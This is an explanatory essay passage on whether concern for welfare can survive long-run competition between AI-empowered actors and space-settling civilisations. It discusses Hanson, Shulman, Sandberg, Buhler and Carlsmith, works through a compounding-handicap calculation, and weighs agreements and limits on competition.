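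The council could protect itself by locking in its values, but then it could never correct a moral mistake. It might instead lock in only the procedure, for example by having AI systems refuse any order that would give one member control over the others. The members would still have to agree on who could change those systems. A dictator with perfectly loyal AI has less to fear from colleagues, so internal contests threaten shared power more than they threaten dictatorship, which they tend to produce.

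### Judging a likely winner

The first step is to estimate whether the leader could end up without rivals. This is more likely if its systems are improving at an increasing rate while the others stay the same length of time behind, or if it is building the means to disable rivals rather than to serve customers. Several winners are more likely if the lead changes often and defences are good.

If one actor might win outright, the options it has ruled out are better evidence of how it would use power than the benefits it has promised. For example, a company that has let outsiders verify that its AI would refuse to put one person in charge has given up an option it might want later. It is a bad sign if a company's leaders describe their opponents as evil, want them to suffer, or treat a change of mind as betrayal. The rules for replacing the leader matter as much as the leader's character, because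 the leader may not stay in power.

This check can mislead because a contender's conduct before victory only shows how it behaves while it still needs other people. A patient fanatic would sign a generous agreement and wait until it was safe to break it. Outsiders may also misjudge how far rivals lag behind the leader, because a leader planning to win by force has reason to hide its best systems, and rivals who want more money for their own programmes have reason to exaggerate its lead.

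## Whether concern for welfare survives lasting competition

If no actor ever gains a decisive lead, competition continues to favour some actors over others. A handicap too small to decide a five-year race between AI companies might decide a contest lasting thousands of years. People who study this question mostly write about settling other stars, because that is the longest contest they can think of. Their conclusions are speculative, but their arguments help identify which disadvantages of being considerate would matter in the long run.

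### Hanson's wildfire

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson imagines settlers who spread by sending out "seeds", machines that build a colony where they land and then launch seeds of their own. He assumes that settlers want different things and that each colony makes its own decisions. He also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it goes to whoever arrives first.

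Suppose a fully grown colony can launch 1,000 seeds and one seed in 100 survives the journey. Each colony then has ten successors on average. A colony that left earlier, with enough resources for only 100 seeds, would still have one successor, and that successor would be ahead of all the others. After many generations, the settlers at the front would all descend from colonies that left about as early as they could without dying out. If N is the number of seeds that a colony launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive, selection favours the fastest way of travelling for which

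N / A ≥ 1

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson expects space settlers to be outnumbered if they travel too slowly, stay too long in one place or choose not to multiply. By this reasoning, a colony that spent its first century building hospitals would fall behind one that built only launchers to send out more settlers. Concern for welfare could therefore disappear from the frontier even if every settler who had it kept it for life.

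Hanson admitted that he had hardly considered slower settlers with other aims, or colonies that cooperate. Ten years later, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) described a less desolate result. Leaving a few colonists behind would barely set back the leading settlers, so competition would select against doing so only weakly. The colonists who stayed could then fill the region. Later arrivals wouldn't drive them out, since Hanson assumes that conquering a developed star isn't worth the effort.

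Most settled space would lie far behind the front, so its character would depend largely on what these colonists wanted. That leaves room for concern for welfare but doesn't make it likely. Hanson claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants.

### Expanding first and being kind later

Carl Shulman replied to the wildfire argument in 2012 by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive. In an example of strategy-stealing, they could expand like Locusts until they reached the most distant galaxies, and only then use their resources to create good lives.

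He estimates the loss of speed from the data a probe has to carry, which includes an AI system, maps of the stars and a vast store of technical knowledge. An instruction to create good lives at the end, or just to obey later orders, might add one part in a billion to this data. The data would be a small part of the probe's mass, so the probe might lose only one part in a trillion of its speed. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind.

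Light covers the missing hundredth of a light year in less than four days. A collision with dust or a slightly longer route would cause a longer delay than that, so luck would decide who reached most stars first.

Shulman's argument depends on three conditions:

- **Reachable space is finite.** In endless space, any loss of speed would eventually be fatal. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts could surround them. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, so probes can only ever reach those within some billions of light years.
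- **Probes copy their goals faithfully.** Genes mutate, and a mutation that made a probe forget the happy people might spread. Shulman expects digital records to be far more reliable, because machines can compare copies and correct errors.
- **The Eudaimonians are patient.** They must compete as hard as the Locusts for billions of years and then stop. Hanson accepted the argument on this condition, if they also controlled a large part of the frontier at the start, but thought it required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

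The Eudaimonians would also have to waste resources whenever doing so made them noticeably faster. Shulman expects this to become less useful as the reachable galaxies fill up and fewer places are left to race to, so the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last stars they settled.

The physics gives his view some support. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, supposes that a civilisation makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. With perfect conversion, their speed as a fraction of the speed of light is

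√(1 − f²)

Burning half the mass gives 87% of light speed, and burning nine tenths gives 99.5%. Beyond that, even enormous waste adds very little speed, and dust makes faster travel increasingly dangerous. Sandberg calculates that one solar system's mass and energy could send thousands of tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe. He also points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Probes that fly straight to distant galaxies would go through far fewer.

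Starting resources may matter more than values. Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place, the richer one can reach every destination first by sending a faster probe wherever its rival sends one. This works as long as it can see what its rival is doing and neither has reached the practical speed limit. A poorer group can still win if the richer one plans badly. In Sandberg's example, the richer group flies directly to a star 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would take 361 years to fly there directly, but only 214 if it first gathered resources from nearby stars. A considerate group could use this strategy as well as any other group.

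The first expansion into space might offer a similar opportunity. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a weaker actor could overtake the strongest economy on Earth by being the first to start building a Dyson swarm, a huge cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. Some actors might miss this chance for reasons mostly unrelated to kindness. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* notes that an AI system working for a police force or a company might never settle space because that isn't part of its job.

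### Suffering that can't wait

Jim Buhler objected in 2023 that avoiding suffering is harder to postpone than creating happiness. The Eudaimonians can wait ten billion years to create happy people, but by then they can't prevent the suffering their expansion has already caused. His earlier essay, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, argues that the civilisations with the most territory will tend to be those whose values favour expansion. In it, he takes Shulman's reply seriously and accepts that selection may be weak between some sets of values.

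Buhler later argues that selection would particularly disfavour concern about suffering. A war with another civilisation could cause terrible suffering, so a considerate civilisation has to work out how to avoid one before the two meet. The software that runs its probes might also suffer, perhaps because something like pain helps it learn, and the civilisation would have to investigate this before making billions of copies. It would also need better protection against errors and hackers, because a failed attempt to create happy minds could produce miserable ones. That would be a disaster for the Eudaimonians but no particular loss to the Locusts.

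To compare actors, Buhler defines a *disvalue penalty*, the amount of harm, by an actor's own standards, that it would be responsible for if it created as much value as it could. He chooses the units so that one unit of value outweighs one unit of suffering. An actor that expects to cause 2 units of suffering for every 10 units of value has a penalty of 0.2. An actor that doesn't care about suffering has a penalty of zero, however much suffering it causes.

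An actor with a high penalty has more reason to slow down, but Buhler gives no way to convert the penalty into lost speed. A civilisation with a penalty of 0.2 might delay expansion by a few decades or never leave home. He is deeply uncertain about the size of the effect. A reader of his earlier essay thought this kind of selection was extremely weak between civilisations and fairly weak within them. The reader pointed out that the people now trying to control the most advanced AI seem more expansion-minded than average, but not drastically so.

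Considerate people might instead join the ruthless settlers and argue for more care. Buhler expects this to fail gradually, because those who pushed hard would slow the project down and lose their places in it, leaving people who rarely objected.

How much Buhler's objection matters depends on whether caution sets a considerate civilisation back once or repeatedly. Suppose it spends 50 years designing probe software that can't suffer, while its rival leaves at once. By Sandberg's formula for delays, it can still reach a galaxy a billion light years away first if it flies about one part in 20 million faster. But it would lose the nearby stars, and with them some of the resources it needed to fly faster. If the painless software also ran 1% slower than ordinary software, the civilisation would face that disadvantage again at every colony.

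Another reader of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* compared the most advanced technology to the top of a mountain. If several paths lead there, people who refuse to cause suffering can take one that doesn't require it. If the only path requires suffering, they have to give up their principles or let someone else get there first. Nobody knows whether there is more than one path to that technology.

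### How a small handicap compounds

A simple calculation, which none of these writers makes, shows how much a repeated cost could matter in a very long contest. Suppose a ruthless actor grows by a factor of F while a considerate one grows at a rate that is lower by a share t. If the ruthless actor's growth rate is g and the contest lasts for a time T, then F = e^(gT). The considerate actor grows by e^((1 − t)gT), which equals F^(1 − t). Dividing one by the other shows how many times larger the ruthless actor ends up:

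F / F^(1 − t) = F^t

If they started equal, the considerate actor's final share is 1/(1 + F^t).

| Growth of the ruthless actor | Concern costs 0.1% of the growth rate | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 times, as in a century of 3% growth | 49.9% | 49% | 43% |
| A billion times, as in 30 doublings | 49.5% | 45% | 11% |
| 10^40 times | 48% | 28% | 0.01% |

Settling the universe would involve growth of roughly the size shown in the last row. If an AI company started with two gigawatts of power, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, and ended up with the output of 10^22 stars, its power would have grown by a factor of about 2 × 10^39.

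An actor can easily acquire a handicap of 10%, for example by giving a tenth of its profits to people in need while its rival reinvests everything. Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid this handicap by giving nothing away until they have finished growing. Even a handicap of 2% throughout the period in the last row would leave the considerate actor with only about 14%.

Considerate actors who start with a large majority of resources can keep it if their handicap is small, but not if it is large. If they started with 99% of all resources, a 1% handicap in growth rate would still leave them with more than 97% after resources had grown by a factor of 10^40, but a 10% handicap would leave them with about 1%.

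Several things could make the true figures less extreme. Growth in space can't stay exponential, because nothing travels faster than light. Once settlers expand at a steady speed, their territory grows only with the cube of time, so a handicap stops compounding in this way. From then on, the order of arrival may decide who gets what. Concern could also be a net advantage if trustworthy actors found more partners, as they did in some of the repeated games. Even with a tiny share of the total, an actor may still be far richer than when it started. In the last row, even the actor with a 10% handicap grows by a factor of 10^36.

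### Locust-like values

Most rivals want resources for some purpose, so they have a reason to agree not to waste them. Carlsmith worries about *locust-like values*, which treat growing and consuming as ends in themselves. Someone who wanted to turn a galaxy into paperclips wouldn't destroy it to reach the next galaxy 1% sooner, because then there would be no paperclips. A locust-like actor would destroy the galaxy, and would have no reason to sign an agreement against doing so.

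Shulman's argument doesn't fully answer this, because his Eudaimonians copy the Locusts only as long as doing so leaves more resources for good lives in the end. If burning whole galaxies gave a large and lasting advantage, copying the Locusts would destroy the resources the Eudaimonians wanted for those lives. Sandberg's speed formula makes such an advantage in travel look unlikely. War might be different, since a bigger arsenal could help however much an actor had already put into weapons.

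If Carlsmith is right that competition favours those who come to value power for its own sake, locusts could emerge without anyone designing them. For example, a company founded to cure malaria might care mostly about market share after 30 years. An audience member pointed out to Carlsmith that full locusts don't exist yet and that the first ones would be "half-locusts". These would probably be hard to tell from ordinary ambitious companies.

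Carlsmith doubts that a world of locusts would be worthless. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. If any mind that understands itself and its surroundings is conscious, a locust world would be full of consciousness. He is less hopeful about pleasure. He also doubts that useful things will always be beautiful, since most missiles are not. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but that wouldn't make anyone kind to the weak. He compares such a world to wild nature, which some people admire and others find horrible.

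Hanson likewise thinks that settlers at the front could find value and happiness in their hard lives, as poor farmers have throughout history. But consciousness without concern for welfare could be worse than no consciousness. A locust would not object to keeping its workers in constant pain if they worked slightly faster. Carlsmith thinks a very bad result is likely enough that people shouldn't simply let unlimited competition run.

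### Defence and early shares

A slow-growing civilisation can keep what it has if defence is easier than attack. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%. On that estimate, doing nothing about locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's value on average. Distances in space are so great that whoever reaches a star first can defend it with few resources, while an attacker would have to send far more to take it.

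The 80% figure is an intuition about wars that nobody has fought. Settlers also keep what they claim in Hanson's and Sandberg's models, but both models assume this, so they aren't independent evidence for it. Sandberg's reason is that a losing defender could destroy its own resources and leave the invader with nothing. That would deter an invader who wanted the resources, but not one who only wanted a rival gone.

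The same commenter mentioned *vacuum decay*, a danger that ordinary defences couldn't stop. It is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If it is possible to trigger vacuum decay, a small group could threaten the whole settled universe.

Strong defences also protect whoever arrives first, whether kind or cruel. If locusts settle three quarters of the galaxies first, the Eudaimonians can't take those galaxies from them. Secure property therefore helps considerate actors most if someone divides the resources before the race starts.

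Suppose two actors agree to take half the reachable galaxies each, and both can enforce the agreement. If the ruthless actor needs 1,000 years of growth to fill its half, an actor that grows 10% more slowly needs about 1,110 years to fill the other. In the earlier calculation, the slower actor could lose almost everything, but here it only finishes about 110 years later. Neither actor has a reason to burn galaxies for speed, because neither gains anything by arriving early.

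A ruthless actor would agree to divide control only if it expected to do worse in a race or feared a war, so a division is easiest to reach while nobody knows who would win. The division would make the starting shares permanent, which is hard to defend if they only reflect who owned the most computers when the agreement was made. Like any agreement to share control, it would protect only those whose consent was needed.

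### Estimating the handicap now

The AI race already involves both one-time and recurring delays. Anthropic's six-week training delay happened once, but its 14-day trial rule on using new models for research would apply to every generation. If a generation otherwise took six months, the rule would lengthen each cycle by up to 8%, and probably less because other work would continue. An 8% longer cycle would slow growth by about 7%, which wouldn't show for years but could eventually matter a great deal.

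It is therefore useful to ask whether an actor's concern for welfare requires repeated sacrifices, and whether the actor could postpone them without harming anyone. Concern is more likely to survive if careful actors recover after each sacrifice and otherwise grow as fast as their rivals. If their rivals' lead grows by a similar proportion every year, that is a warning sign even while the lead is small.

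Such a gap is easy to miss in a short record. If one actor's growth rate is 10% lower than another's, the faster one will be only 1.26 times larger by the time it has grown tenfold, and one successful product could account for that difference. The opposite mistake is to project a temporary handicap far into the future. A company that refuses to sell eggs from caged hens pays more for every egg today, but this extra cost would disappear if someone learned to make cheaper eggs without hens.

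### Limiting the competition

Carlsmith's remedy, restricting the competition, could mean forbidding anyone to create agents with locust-like values, or limiting settlement, reproduction, weapons or new technology. He thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such restriction, at least for locusts. But he compares it to Cronus swallowing his children so that none of them could overthrow him.

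Hanson says complete control would require a central government to stay strong and stable for a million years, while settlers worked to prevent unusual personalities among their neighbours, their descendants and even their own future selves. A government with that much control could also stop people from criticising it. If a ruthless person took it over, the powers meant to keep ruthless actors out would protect him.

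The controllers might also mean well but stop learning. Carlsmith mentions guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out and then do worse work. In the 1630s Japan's rulers banned their subjects from travelling abroad and shut out most foreign traders. The country then had about two centuries of peace, but in 1853 it couldn't keep out American warships. A civilisation that had limited its own growth could be equally helpless against aliens who hadn't. Carlsmith doubts any are within reach, because he thinks life is probably very rare.

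Limits on competition needn't cover everything. An audience member told Carlsmith that his conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies have done with capitalism, and he agreed that it wasn't a big departure. A ban on child labour, for example, lets factories compete on everything except the use of children. A similar rule for AI could forbid training methods that make systems suffer and leave developers free to compete in other ways. Considerate developers would then no longer be at a disadvantage for avoiding those methods, because their competitors would have to avoid them too. The rule would still need inspectors with the power to stop anyone who breaks it.

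In space, the chance to set limits may not last. Hanson expects that while the economy around Earth is growing quickly, later and better ships could overtake settlers who broke the rules. Once growth slows and the fastest settlers are far away, nobody could catch them. Sandberg agrees that the rules must be set before the settlers lose contact with one another. He thinks bad rules, or none, could lead to enormous waste, because resources may be worth up to 10^30 times more if their owners save them for the distant future.

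That means writing the rules early, when people know least about what they are regulating. If the settlers' machines could never change the rules, a mistake made in the first century would spread to every galaxy they reached. Shulman suggests that probes could obey later orders. This would let people correct such mistakes, but it would also give whoever controlled the transmitter power over the settlers.
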